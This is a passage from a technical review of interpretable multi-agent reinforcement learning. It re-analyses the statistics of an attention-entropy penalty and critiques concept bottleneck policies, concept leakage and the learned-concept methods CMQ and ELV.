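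The performance results probably come from 200 episodes rather than 50, as the collision-free rates also suggest. In navigation with four robots and the penalty, the rate is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.07. One collision in 200 episodes would give a rate of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.07, whereas one in 50 would give 0.98 and 0.14. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the calculations below use both episode counts.

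### A loss that the tests could miss

Kailas and colleagues checked their comparisons with significance tests. A result that isn't significant means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may be equally compatible with a serious loss, and a confidence interval shows how large that loss could be. For two averages that differ by $d$, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ across $n$ episodes each, the approximate 95% interval is

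$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}} .$$

For a rate $p$ of yes-or-no outcomes, $s^2 = p(1-p)$. (Navigation success is defined as a fraction of robots, but its reported standard deviations match yes-or-no outcomes, as if an episode counted only when every robot arrived.)

| Change with the penalty | Estimate | 95% interval, 50 episodes | 95% interval, 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 robots: success (points) | −2 | −10.5 to 6.5 | −6.3 to 2.3 |
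| Navigation, 5 robots: success (points) | 10 | −3.9 to 23.9 | 3.1 to 16.9 |
| Passage, 4 robots: reward | −12.4 | −21.3 to −3.5 | −16.9 to −7.9 |
| Passage, 4 robots: collision-free (points) | −26 | −44.8 to −7.2 | −35.4 to −16.6 |
| Discovery, 4 robots: time (steps) | 39.6 | −4.4 to 83.7 | 17.6 to 61.7 |

The discovery result shows why the number of episodes matters. With 50 episodes, the penalty might have slowed the team by 84 steps or not at all, but with 200 it clearly slowed this team. That difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 comparisons in the paper's main performance results. The loss of reward in passage appears with either 50 or 200 episodes, though with 50 it wouldn't be significant after the same correction.

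The navigation result is the kind that people tend to read as "no loss". The success rate fell by only 2 points, and neither interval excludes zero. But they don't exclude a drop of 6 points either, or of 10 if there were only 50 episodes. (With so few failures the formula makes the intervals slightly too narrow, so the real uncertainty is a little greater.)

A non-inferiority test is better suited to the claim that a penalty does no harm. The researchers choose in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They then test whether the data rule out a loss that large or larger by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. If an operator would accept a loss of up to 5 points of success, the lower end of the interval has to be above −5. Four-robot navigation fails this test with both 50 and 200 episodes.

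Assuming 200 episodes, six of the nine combinations of task and team size pass on success rate. The failures are four-robot navigation and discovery with three and four robots. The discovery intervals reach down to about −11 points with three robots and −7 with four. Failing the test means that the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of that size, but it does not prove that the penalty did harm. The margin also has to suit the measure, and the test on success rate does not measure the extra collisions in passage.

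### Early in training and in larger teams

The penalty looks better in the two further checks on blind navigation. The average times in these checks are consistent with 40 episodes per condition, so the results are less precise than the main ones.

A fifth of the way through training, the team of three had a success rate of 0.75 with the penalty and 0.22 without it, and its average time was 72 steps instead of 128. Reward again moved in the opposite direction from success and was slightly lower with the penalty, at 2.11 against 2.34. By the halfway point, the success rates were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.97. The penalty may have helped the robots learn faster, as regularisers sometimes do, but the early advantage made no difference to their final performance.

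In teams larger than those used in training, success was higher with the penalty in six of the nine combinations of training size and test size, the same in one and lower in two. The largest gains came from the policies trained with five robots:

| Robots in the test | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | Collision-free without penalty | Collision-free with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
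| 6 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The three rows are not three independent pieces of evidence, because they appear to use the same pair of policies, and the policy trained with the penalty was already ahead with five robots. Still, a robot that concentrates on a few teammates might well cope better in a larger team.

### Episodes cannot stand in for training runs

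These intervals measure variation between episodes, such as whether the robots started in awkward positions, but not variation between training runs. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce policies of quite different quality, and running one policy for more episodes just measures that policy more precisely.

Suppose success rates vary between training runs with standard deviation $\tau$ and between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $K$ training runs per condition and $n$ episodes per run, the standard error of the difference between the two conditions is

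$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)} .$$

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If $\tau$ were 5 points and the researchers had trained one policy per condition, the interval would extend at least 14 points on each side of the estimate, however many episodes they ran. With the same $\tau$, if the penalty made no difference, they would need about 16 training runs per condition to have an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin.

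Neither the full paper nor the short version gives the number of training runs, so the 200 episodes could be 50 from each of four policies. In that case, the reported standard deviations mix the two kinds of variation, and the intervals above are still too narrow because episodes that share a policy are not independent.

Some results suggest that $\tau$ may be large. Without the penalty, passage success was 1.0 with three robots, 0.69 with four and 0.91 with five. Nothing obvious makes four robots harder to coordinate than five, so the increase from 0.69 to 1.0 with the penalty may partly reflect an unlucky run without it. In navigation, policies trained with four robots and tested with five had success rates of 0.92 without the penalty and 1.0 with it, while policies trained with five had rates of only 0.80 and 0.90. The policies trained with five robots evidently had room to improve, and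 the difference between them may depend on where training happened to stop.

The same doubt applies to the losses. A second set of training runs might reverse the loss of reward in passage, or make it worse.

### One weight per task

Passage and discovery both had a penalty weight of 50, but the penalty's strength differed because training rescales the advantages in discovery but not in passage. Only one weight was tried per task, so the results don't show whether a weight of 5 would have avoided the extra collisions in passage, or whether the penalty in navigation could have been much heavier without hurting performance. The bound on lost return can't be used to answer either question, because it assumes perfect optimisation and the paper doesn't report how far attention entropy fell.

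Earlier methods for reducing communication between agents often reduced reward as well. In *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) analysed the messages of a team trained without limits to find how much communication it could drop without losing reward. They treated tighter limits, which do reduce reward, as a separate problem. A sweep over $\lambda$ could similarly look for the point where the attention penalty starts to reduce reward.

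The rest of the set-up put the penalty at a disadvantage. To keep the comparison of explanations unbiased, Kailas and colleagues took settings such as the learning rate and network size from earlier work or chose them according to how well the policy trained without the penalty performed. Settings that suit one training objective may not suit another, so some of the losses might disappear after retuning. Kailas and colleagues don't explain how they chose the penalty weights. If they picked the weights that gave the best performance, that would have favoured the penalty.

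### Return in other work on sparse attention and communication

Researchers also limit attention and messages to save bandwidth. The survey *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists entropy limits on attention and caps on the number of messages among the methods for this. This work offers some independent evidence of how sparsity affects performance, though it usually aims to reduce communication rather than improve explanations.

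The closest experiment is in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (Zhang, Zhong and Yu, 2026), which added an entropy penalty to five existing communication methods in a traffic task with five cars on a 7 × 7 grid. The penalty applies to the messages themselves. It treats the absolute sizes of the numbers in a message as shares of a total, so the entropy is low when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. A low-entropy message can still carry a lot of information, because even a single number can. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 0.74 to 0.90 for CommNet, from 0.76 to 0.96 for TarMAC, from 0.85 to over 0.98 for IC3Net and from 0.893 to over 0.999 for MAGIC. GA-Comm stayed at about 0.94 but learned faster.

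Zhang and colleagues also used IC3Net to run the kind of sweep that is missing for the attention penalty. In their loss, $\alpha$ sets the penalty's share of the total, and $\beta$ eases the penalty as the success rate rises. They report that every combination beat training without the penalty. The best was $\alpha = 0.03$ with $\beta = 0.4$, while $\alpha = 0.02$ with $\beta = 0.7$ did much worse than the others and varied the most. They attribute the poor result to penalising necessary communication too heavily, but that can't be right, because a larger $\beta$ makes their penalty milder, and the best combination had the larger $\alpha$ and the smaller $\beta$. Unstable training seems a likelier cause.

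The best evidence on variation between training runs comes from single-agent experiments. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of each of several video games and tested them on new levels. They penalised the network when the fraction of open attention paths differed from a target, usually 5%, and trained each version ten times.

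| Game | Levels | Return with dense attention | Return with sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | Training | 5.33 | 13.24 |
| Dodgeball | New | 3.85 | 10.95 |
| Maze | Training | 5.78 | 9.77 |
| Maze | New | 4.88 | 5.41 |

In dodgeball, an agent mostly needs to watch its immediate surroundings, and every degree of sparsity tested improved return on new levels. In a maze, almost the whole picture matters, and the gain on new levels is small enough to be chance. Sparse attention also did better on the training levels in nine of the ten tabulated games. A perfect optimiser would have done at least as well on those levels with dense attention, so the gain must come from easier training. However, the sparse version also has extra network parts and randomly drops attention links, and either could have helped.

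A single run can also be misleading. The ten dense-attention runs in dodgeball have a standard error of 0.69 on new levels, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 2.2, more than half their average return.

*Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teams that penalises links between groups of agents more than links within a group, whereas an entropy penalty does not distinguish between teammates in this way. In nine combat scenarios with teams of up to 100 agents, the method had its best results where agents play different roles. Sparse attention also helped in *Discrete Diffusion for Complex and Congested Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026), where a learned model proposes routes for 190 to 252 agents and a search algorithm repairs the conflicts. Repairs succeeded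 more often when each agent attended only to the most relevant agents nearby than when every agent attended to all the others, which also took about 12% longer to run. Most conflicts in a crowded map are local, so little useful information was lost.

Shrinking the messages can also have little effect on task performance. *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports comparable performance with 67–83% fewer numbers per message.

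Other experiments show a benefit from more communication. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) tests a variant of MAPPO in StarCraft combat where each agent is linked to about half of the others. The agents performed fairly well when messages travelled across only one link, and better when they could travel further. Zhang and colleagues found that a second round of messages raised the final success rate of four of their five methods.

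Whether sparsity helps or hurts can depend on the training method. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares sparse and dense graphs on a very hard StarCraft map, with ten training runs for each. QMIX, a value decomposition method, improved with a sparse graph, which let each agent take a few teammates' actions into account, and got worse with a dense one. DCG, which uses the graph to search for a good joint action, did worse with the same sparse graph than with a dense one, possibly because its search becomes less accurate with fewer links.

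## Policies that must name human concepts before they act

Attention weights can show which teammate's message a robot drew on, but not what the robot took from it. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named features that people can read. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) studied these layers in ordinary prediction. In one example, a network predicts features that a doctor would recognise in a medical image, such as bone spurs, and a second network estimates the severity of arthritis from those features alone. Two groups applied the idea to teams of agents in 2022. Zabounidis and colleagues used it for robots playing tag, and Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, in *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, used it to detect whether agents coordinate. Both results are early, and most later work has been on single agents or images.

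### From observation to concept to action

In a concept policy model, as Zabounidis and colleagues call their design, an encoder first turns an agent's observation $z$ into a list of numbers $x$. The encoder has a recurrent layer, which carries information over from earlier time steps. From $x$, the concept layer $c$ predicts $j$ numbers that stand for the concepts. An optional residual layer $r$ passes on another $k$ numbers that have no assigned meaning. An action head, made of a few more layers, turns the two lists into a probability for each action $u$:

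$$\pi(u \mid z) = \mathrm{head}\big([\,c(x) \,\|\, r(x)\,]\big), \qquad x = \mathrm{encoder}(z).$$

During training, a program written by an expert supplies the true value $v_i$ of each concept, and an auxiliary loss penalises wrong predictions $\hat v_i$:

$$L = L^{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda \sum_i L_i(v_i, \hat v_i).$$

For a continuous concept, such as the distance to an opponent, $L_i$ is the squared error. For a categorical concept, it is the focal loss, a version of the usual classification loss designed for rare categories. Zabounidis and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10.

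A hard model has no residual ($k = 0$), so the action head receives only the concept values. A soft model has one ($k > 0$), which helps when the concepts leave out something the task needs. (Work on image models uses "hard" differently. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) it describes models that round each concept to yes or no.)

A soft model could copy the concepts into its residual and ignore the concept layer. To discourage this, Zabounidis and colleagues whiten the two lists together. If $y$ is the combined list for one observation, $\mu$ its average over a batch, and $D$ and $\Lambda$ the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, whitening gives

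$$y' = D\,\Lambda^{-1/2} D^\top (y - \mu).$$

Full whitening gives every number in $y'$ a variance of 1 and no correlation with any other. It also makes training unstable, so the method uses an iterative approximation and stops after two rounds, which removes only part of the correlation.

Even full whitening could leave information about the concepts in the residual, because correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a residual number equals its square. The two have zero correlation, yet the residual reveals whether the concept is zero. Whitening also decorrelates the concepts from one another, although real features are often correlated. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) object to assuming uncorrelated concepts in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They instead penalise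 the mutual information between the concept list and the residual, which is zero only if the two are statistically independent.

### Robots playing tag

In the tag game, attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. An agent can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes the opponent from play. The defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. Only the defenders learn. The attackers follow scripts that have them sweep along the left, sweep along the right or move at random. Each defender observes the position, velocity, orientation and tagged status of every agent.

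The expert chose five concepts. Range is whether an opponent is close enough to tag, strategy is which script the attackers are following, and target is which opponent to pursue. Orientation is the relative angle to each opponent, and position is the distance to each. With two robots a side, the hard model's concepts take up 13 numbers. The soft model has only range, strategy and target, which take up 9 numbers, plus a residual of 23. The plain model has no concepts and passes on 128 unlabelled numbers.

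The table gives the defenders' win rates. In the "corrected" columns, a program called an oracle overwrote wrong concept predictions with the true values at every time step.

| Setting | Hard | Soft | Plain | Hard, corrected | Soft, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 a side | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Simulation, 3 a side | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Simulation, 5 a side | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
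| Real robots, 2 a side | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

For the real games, the researchers ran the simulated policies on small wheeled robots without further training, using a motion capture system to supply the observations. In 20 episodes each, the plain model won 7 and the hard model won 5, with approximate 95% intervals of 18–57% and 11–47%, so the results don't show which was better. But the hard model's fall from 0.83 to 0.25 is far too large to be chance.

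The concept values show where the hard model failed. Its typical error (the root of the reported mean squared error) in the angle to an opponent was about 18 degrees in simulation and about 107 degrees on the real robots. If opponents are equally likely to be in any direction, always guessing "straight ahead" gives an error of 104 degrees. The model also named the wrong target 92% of the time, while choosing between two opponents at random would be wrong about half the time.

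When given the true concepts, the same action head won 19 of 20 games, so the fault was in the part of the network that predicts the concepts. A plain network allows no comparable test. Correcting the concepts is unrealistic when operating robots, though, because no person could check every concept for every robot at every time step, and a team that has a program for computing the true concepts doesn't need a network to predict them.

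Partial corrections were less reliable. Correcting only orientation and position gave a win rate of 0.80, but correcting range and target as well gave 0.60. The difference is four games in 20, so it may be due to chance. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute it partly to more errors in the strategy concept, which they had left uncorrected. The soft model won two games without corrections and none with them. The researchers suspect its residual carried errors from the move to real robots, which the oracle could not correct.

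Interventions in simulation also tested whether the concepts affect the defenders' actions. Setting range to "yes" made tagging much more likely. Setting strategy to "left" or "right" moved the defenders to that side, and giving both defenders the same target lowered their win rate. These effects are better evidence of faithfulness than accurate concept predictions, because a policy could predict a concept perfectly and never use it.

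### Why a higher win rate does not make interpretability free

In the simulated game with two robots a side, the hard model beat the plain one by 64 percentage points. The experiment does not support the conclusion that making a policy readable does not hurt its performance, or that a readable policy plays better because it is readable.

The simulated win rates come from two training runs per model. With two robots a side, the two hard runs had nearly the same win rate, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The soft runs averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which would fit one run that won about 86% of its games and another that won about 16%. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the hard model's lead is statistically significant over 100 episodes, but that test does not cover variation between training runs. Their learning curves for two robots a side cover five runs.

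The plain model was also a weak baseline. It had learned to drive in circles while constantly trying to tag, whatever the attackers did. That probably explains why its performance didn't drop on the real robots, since its behavior didn't depend on detecting the attackers correctly. Beating it doesn't show how a concept policy would compare with a competent plain one. The comparison may also have put the plain model at a disadvantage. All three models share one architecture and differ only in the sizes of the concept and residual layers, so the plain model's signals also went through the whitening step, which standard MAPPO doesn't have.

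The most serious problem is that the concept models received expert labels and the plain model did not. When the researchers removed orientation and position from the hard model, its win rate fell to 0.23 with two robots a side and 0.27 with three, not far above the plain model's. When they kept only those two concepts, its win rates were 0.80 and 0.72. Almost the whole gain came from angles and distances that can be calculated from the observations with simple geometry. The encoder learned this geometry directly from the labels.

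The missing control is a policy that is trained with the same labels and auxiliary loss but predicts the concepts in a side branch that doesn't feed into the action head.

| Policy | Receives concept labels | Must act through the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | no |
| Missing control | yes | no |
| Hard | yes | yes |

The gap between the first two policies would measure how much the labels improve task performance, and the gap between the last two would measure how much the bottleneck reduces it. The soft model is the closest substitute in the paper, but it was trained without the two labels that mattered most.

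*Concept Bottleneck Models* includes this control for supervised prediction. The bottleneck models had about the same error as standard models. Standard models that also learned to predict the concepts as an extra task had lower error than both, but nobody can intervene on their concepts. In reinforcement learning, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained single agents to predict the true hidden state of their environment as a side task. This helped very little on simple tasks, where PPO already recovered the state, and helped more where the basic learner failed. The plain tag policy was failing, so the labels alone might have been enough to make it work.

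The same doubt applies to a later result by Oguntola and colleagues. In their game, one adversary tries to work out which landmark is the target while the other agents try to prevent this. Concept layers raised the other agents' average reward over five training runs from 1.889 to 2.209. But the labels included the target's identity, which neither side observes directly. The adversary also had concept layers, so part of the change could have come from how it played.

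### Does a larger residual make a policy harder to explain?

Zabounidis and colleagues conjectured that a policy becomes less interpretable as its residual grows, because the action head can rely more on unlabelled numbers. They did not measure this, and comparing their soft and hard models doesn't test it, because the models differ in their concepts as well as in the residual. In the closest comparison, a hard model with only the range, strategy and target concepts won 23% of its games, while the soft model, which had the same concepts and a residual, won 51%. This shows how much the residual improved performance, but not how much the policy still used its concepts.

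Members of the same group later tested the question on image classifiers. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, replaced each image's predicted concepts with those of another, randomly chosen image. If a classifier relies on its concepts and they are sufficient for the task, its accuracy should collapse. These are their results for 200 species of birds:

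| Classifier | Normal accuracy | With true concepts | With another image's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Residual, no safeguard | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Residual with whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Residual with mutual-information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The four classifiers' accuracies are within 4 points of one another in normal use, but the classifiers differ greatly in how much they depend on their concepts. The classifier with whitening, the safeguard from the tag experiment, still named 60% of the birds correctly when given another image's concepts. Correcting the concepts doesn't reveal this problem, because the classifiers with whitening and with the mutual-information penalty are equally accurate when given the true concepts.

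Without a safeguard, larger residuals weakened the effect of correcting concepts, as the conjecture predicts. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty largely prevented this. All of these tests used images, where each prediction is independent of the others. The tag paper has no test with swapped concepts, so it is unknown how much its soft policies depended on their concepts.

### Detecting coordination by overwriting concepts

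*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes the other early design, the concept bottleneck policy, in full. The policy has no residual, so it is a hard model in the sense used here. Each agent trains its own policy with PPO. The network receives a picture of the 5 × 5 block of grid cells around the agent, plus the agent's position and orientation. It predicts the concepts and chooses an action from those predictions alone. In a cooking game where two agents bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver soup, the concepts include where each agent is, which way it faces, what it is carrying and how far the soup has cooked. The simulator provides the true values of these concepts.

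Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 10, and measured the average reward over 100 test episodes with five random seeds. For $\lambda$ up to 0.5, the concept policies matched PPO in every environment. Above 0.75 they did worse, and at 5 and above their reward fell to zero in all but the simplest kitchen.

The collapse doesn't show that interpretable policies must perform worse. If the concepts are sufficient for cooking and the agents can predict them, a perfect optimiser could satisfy both parts of the loss. Grupen explains that at high $\lambda$ the concept loss dominates the gradient, so training barely improves the reward. A cap on the total size of the gradient may have made this worse by reducing the reward's contribution. The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on how each program scales its losses, and Zabounidis and colleagues trained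 successfully with a weight of 10.

Grupen and colleagues concluded that their method achieves interpretability without sacrificing performance. For small $\lambda$, that is true relative to their baseline, which was the same network with the concept loss switched off, so its information also had to pass through the narrow layer. The comparison shows that giving the layer's numbers a meaning did not reduce reward, but it can't show whether a network without a narrow layer would have done better. The concept policies also had labels to learn from, which may have offset some of the performance lost to the constraint.

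Grupen mainly used these policies to study teamwork. To test whether an agent coordinated with its teammate, Grupen overwrote all the agent's concepts about the teammate with a fixed value and measured the team's reward. The simplest kitchen has ingredients and tools on both sides, so two agents can share the work or each cook alone. In one trained team, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes, and the intervention caused a severe loss of reward. In another team, the agents worked separately and the intervention did not reduce reward. In a kitchen with a barrier that forces agents to pass items across, the intervention reduced reward almost to zero for every policy.

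Overwriting an agent's concepts about itself tests whether the agent contributes at all. When this was done to an agent that stood still for the whole episode, the team's reward did not change. In a game of capture the flag, one agent's performance depended on its own flag and the opposing attacker, which suggested that it was defending. Its teammate's performance depended on both flags and every other agent, which suggested that it was attacking. Recordings of the games confirmed both roles.

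The coordination test only detects agents that react to one another, but agents can also coordinate without reacting. Two robots can divide a task by always taking opposite sides, without checking where the other is. An earlier chapter of Grupen's dissertation, on pursuit, describes agents that coordinated through fixed roles even though they couldn't observe their teammates. Intervening on teammate concepts would leave such a team's reward unchanged, so the test would wrongly classify its members as independent.

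### When a concept carries more than its name

Oddly, when Grupen overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time in the cooking task, only overwriting the teammate's orientation lowered the reward. The reward fell even with orientation values that the agents had often encountered, so unfamiliar input was not the cause. After retraining without the orientation concept, the agents depended on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Grupen takes this as a sign that the agents had learned brittle conventions, but concept leakage could produce the same pattern.

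Leakage means that a predicted concept carries information that doesn't belong to its meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that stores the name of a basketball team in its "young" concept because this helps it to predict "male". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it by

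$$I(\hat C_i ; Y) > I(C_i ; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $\hat C_i$ the predicted concept, $C_i$ its true value and $Y$ the output the model should produce. In words, the prediction says more about the right answer than the real concept could.

In the tag game, even a tiny error in a concept value could carry information about something else. None of the game's five concepts describes a teammate. Suppose an opponent's true distance is 0.40, and the concept layer outputs 0.41 when a teammate is on the left and 0.39 when the teammate is on the right. The squared error is 0.0001, negligible next to the 0.11 that the hard model averaged in simulation, but the action head could still use the difference to decide which way to turn. An operator would see a distance of about 0.4 both times and would not know why the robot turned left once and right the next time.

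Leakage would also make the interventions misleading. Overwriting the distance with exactly 0.40 would delete the hidden information about the teammate, and the operator would wrongly attribute the change in behaviour to the distance. The "orientation" value in the cooking game might likewise have carried other facts about the teammate. Leakage can also hide how much a bottleneck reduces performance, because a policy with too few named concepts for its task can match an ordinary policy by encoding the missing information in the values of those concepts.

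Neither good performance nor accurate concepts rule out leakage. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value is a more direct test, because a policy that depends on hidden information should then do worse even though its concepts are now more accurate. Grupen ran this test in a game where agents harvest fruit and clean a river, and reward fell very slightly. Some leakage may exist there, but the agents evidently didn't need much of it. The dissertation doesn't report this test for the cooking policies, where it could have helped explain the orientation result.

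The oracle corrections in the tag game amount to the same test. They raised the hard model's win rate in all three simulated settings, which suggests that its concepts carried no hidden information, although the benefit of correcting real errors could have outweighed the loss of such information. But if the hard policies didn't leak, their defenders chose every action without any information about their teammates. In that case, the tag game is weak evidence about interpretable teamwork, because it requires so little teamwork.

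Training can also remove the incentive for leakage. If the reward's gradient never reaches the concept layer, only the labels shape the concept values. Grupen tried this in the simplest kitchen and got about the same reward as with joint training, so success there doesn't seem to require leakage. Oguntola and colleagues also block this gradient.

A residual can leak information regardless of what happens in the concept layer, but removing it can badly hurt performance when the concepts are incomplete. A low leakage score doesn't rule out a similar bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several image models on how much more information about the answer their predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052. One model scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

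### Fewer labels, and mostly single agents

Both early methods need the true concepts throughout training, which is practical only if a simulator can supply them. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) adapted Zabounidis and colleagues' training method to five single-agent games and found that it used between 1 and 15 million labels per game. Their own method, *LICORICE*, needed between 300 and 5,000. It alternates between training the concept layer on a small labelled set and freezing that layer while PPO trains the action head. As the policy improves and reaches new situations, LICORICE collects more labels for observations on which several concept networks disagree.

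With five training runs per game, both methods earned nearly 100% of the reward of a PPO policy that received the true concepts as input. That policy's reward doesn't show how well an unconstrained network would do from the images. When Ye and colleagues replaced the human labels with answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can interpret images, the policies earned 83% and 88% of the maximum in two simple grid games, but less than 25% in the other three.

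*Prism* (2026) compares concept policies with unconstrained ones and reports no measurable loss in performance for single agents that play Go. With one training algorithm, the concept policy appeared stronger, probably because the unconstrained policy was still making random exploratory moves during the test. *Prism* also found that how often a policy uses a concept is a poor guide to that concept's importance. Disabling a concept that was active in 33% of positions lowered the win rate by 9.4 points, while disabling one active in 15.4% lowered it by 48.2.

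Other work changes what a concept can express. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds relations between objects, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) has teams discover their concepts instead of learning them from labels. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) observes that researchers on concept bottlenecks rarely test whether named concepts help the people who supervise agents. In the tag and cooking experiments, programs made all the corrections, and no one measured whether seeing the concepts helped people predict the agents' actions.

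## Concepts that the agents learn for themselves

The tag and cooking agents needed an expert or a simulator to label every concept. Two later systems, both developed mainly at Nanjing University, let the agents form their own concepts without labels while they learn the task. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025) presented CMQ in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and *Escaping Local Views*, from September 2026, describes ELV. Both papers report win rates equal to or above those of black-box methods on most tasks, and Ge and colleagues write that CMQ goes beyond the trade-off between performance and interpretability. The results don't support that claim, because several things unrelated to explanation could have raised the win rates, and neither paper measures how good its explanations are.

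### One value for the team and one for each agent

Both systems build on value decomposition. An action value estimates the return an agent will get from taking an action now. In value decomposition, agent $i$ has a network that calculates action values $Q_i$ from its own history, and a mixing function combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the temporal-difference loss, which is the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and the sum of the reward received and the discounted estimate for the next step. The more $Q_{tot}$ depends on $Q_i$, the more credit or blame agent $i$ receives.

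The simplest method, VDN, adds up the agents' values. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, mixes them with a neural network under one constraint:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Because of this constraint, if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the joint action also has the highest $Q_{tot}$. The mixing network's weights depend on the global state, which is available only during training. After training, the mixing network can be discarded, and the agents act without communicating.

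Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. VDN can't represent these values, because the first switch to B adds 1 and the second adds 7. QMIX can, since switching to B always helps. If the team earned 2 when both chose A, QMIX couldn't represent the values either, because each agent's best choice would then depend on the other's.

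### CMQ explains the credit, not the actions

CMQ replaces QMIX's mixing network with a layer of 16 concepts. For each concept $k$, it calculates two embeddings (lists of numbers) from the global state, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a probability $p_k$ that the concept is present. Each embedding leads to its own weighted sum of the agents' values, $Q_k^+$ or $Q_k^-$. The team's value is

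$$Q_{tot} = \sum_k \alpha_k(s)\,\big[p_k Q_k^+ + (1-p_k)\,Q_k^-\big] + f(s),$$

where $\alpha_k(s)$ is an attention weight and $f(s)$ depends only on the state. Since everything in the brackets is a weighted sum of $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$, the formula simplifies to

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i + f(s).$$

In any state, the 16 concepts reduce to one weight per agent. They may help a developer see how training divided credit among the agents, but they can't explain an action, because each agent chooses its action from $Q_i$ alone. Ge and colleagues describe an intervention in which an expert corrects $p_k$ from 0.1 to 1 in a trained team. This would change the estimate of the team's value, but not any agent's action.

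CMQ therefore leaves the agents' policies as opaque as QMIX's. If it performs as well as QMIX, that shows that a more structured mixing function need not make training worse, but it doesn't show how much making the policies readable would reduce performance.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced the paired embeddings in *Concept Embedding Models*, where they trained image classifiers on human concept labels. During training, they randomly replaced predicted probabilities with the true labels so that the classifier would respond well to corrections. Ge and colleagues include a formula for the same step, but they don't say where the true values would come from, and the only loss they give is the temporal-difference loss.

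### ELV puts the concepts inside the agents

In ELV, the concepts do affect the agents' actions. Each agent condenses its history into 64 numbers and turns these into 16 concept slots. Each slot has a "present" embedding, an "absent" embedding and a probability $p_k$, which mixes the two into a single embedding $c_k$ of 16 numbers.

Next, a variational autoencoder compresses the concepts of all the agents into a shared context $z$ of 32 numbers. (A variational autoencoder squeezes its input into a short random code from which a second network must rebuild some target.) In ELV the target is the global state, so the concepts have to retain information about the whole battle or grid. Each agent then uses $z$ to give its own concepts two sets of attention weights, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, and calculates the value of each action $u$ as

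$$Q_i(u) = b_u + \sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k)\, w_u^\top c_k .$$

A standard mixing function such as QMIX's combines these values during training. The full loss has four parts:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal difference | Wrong estimates of the team's value | 1 |
| Context | Errors in rebuilding the global state from $z$, plus a term that keeps the distribution of $z$ simple | 0.1 |
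| Observation | Errors in rebuilding an agent's observation from its concepts | 0.1 |
| Prediction | Errors in predicting an agent's next concepts from its current concepts and action | 0.05 |

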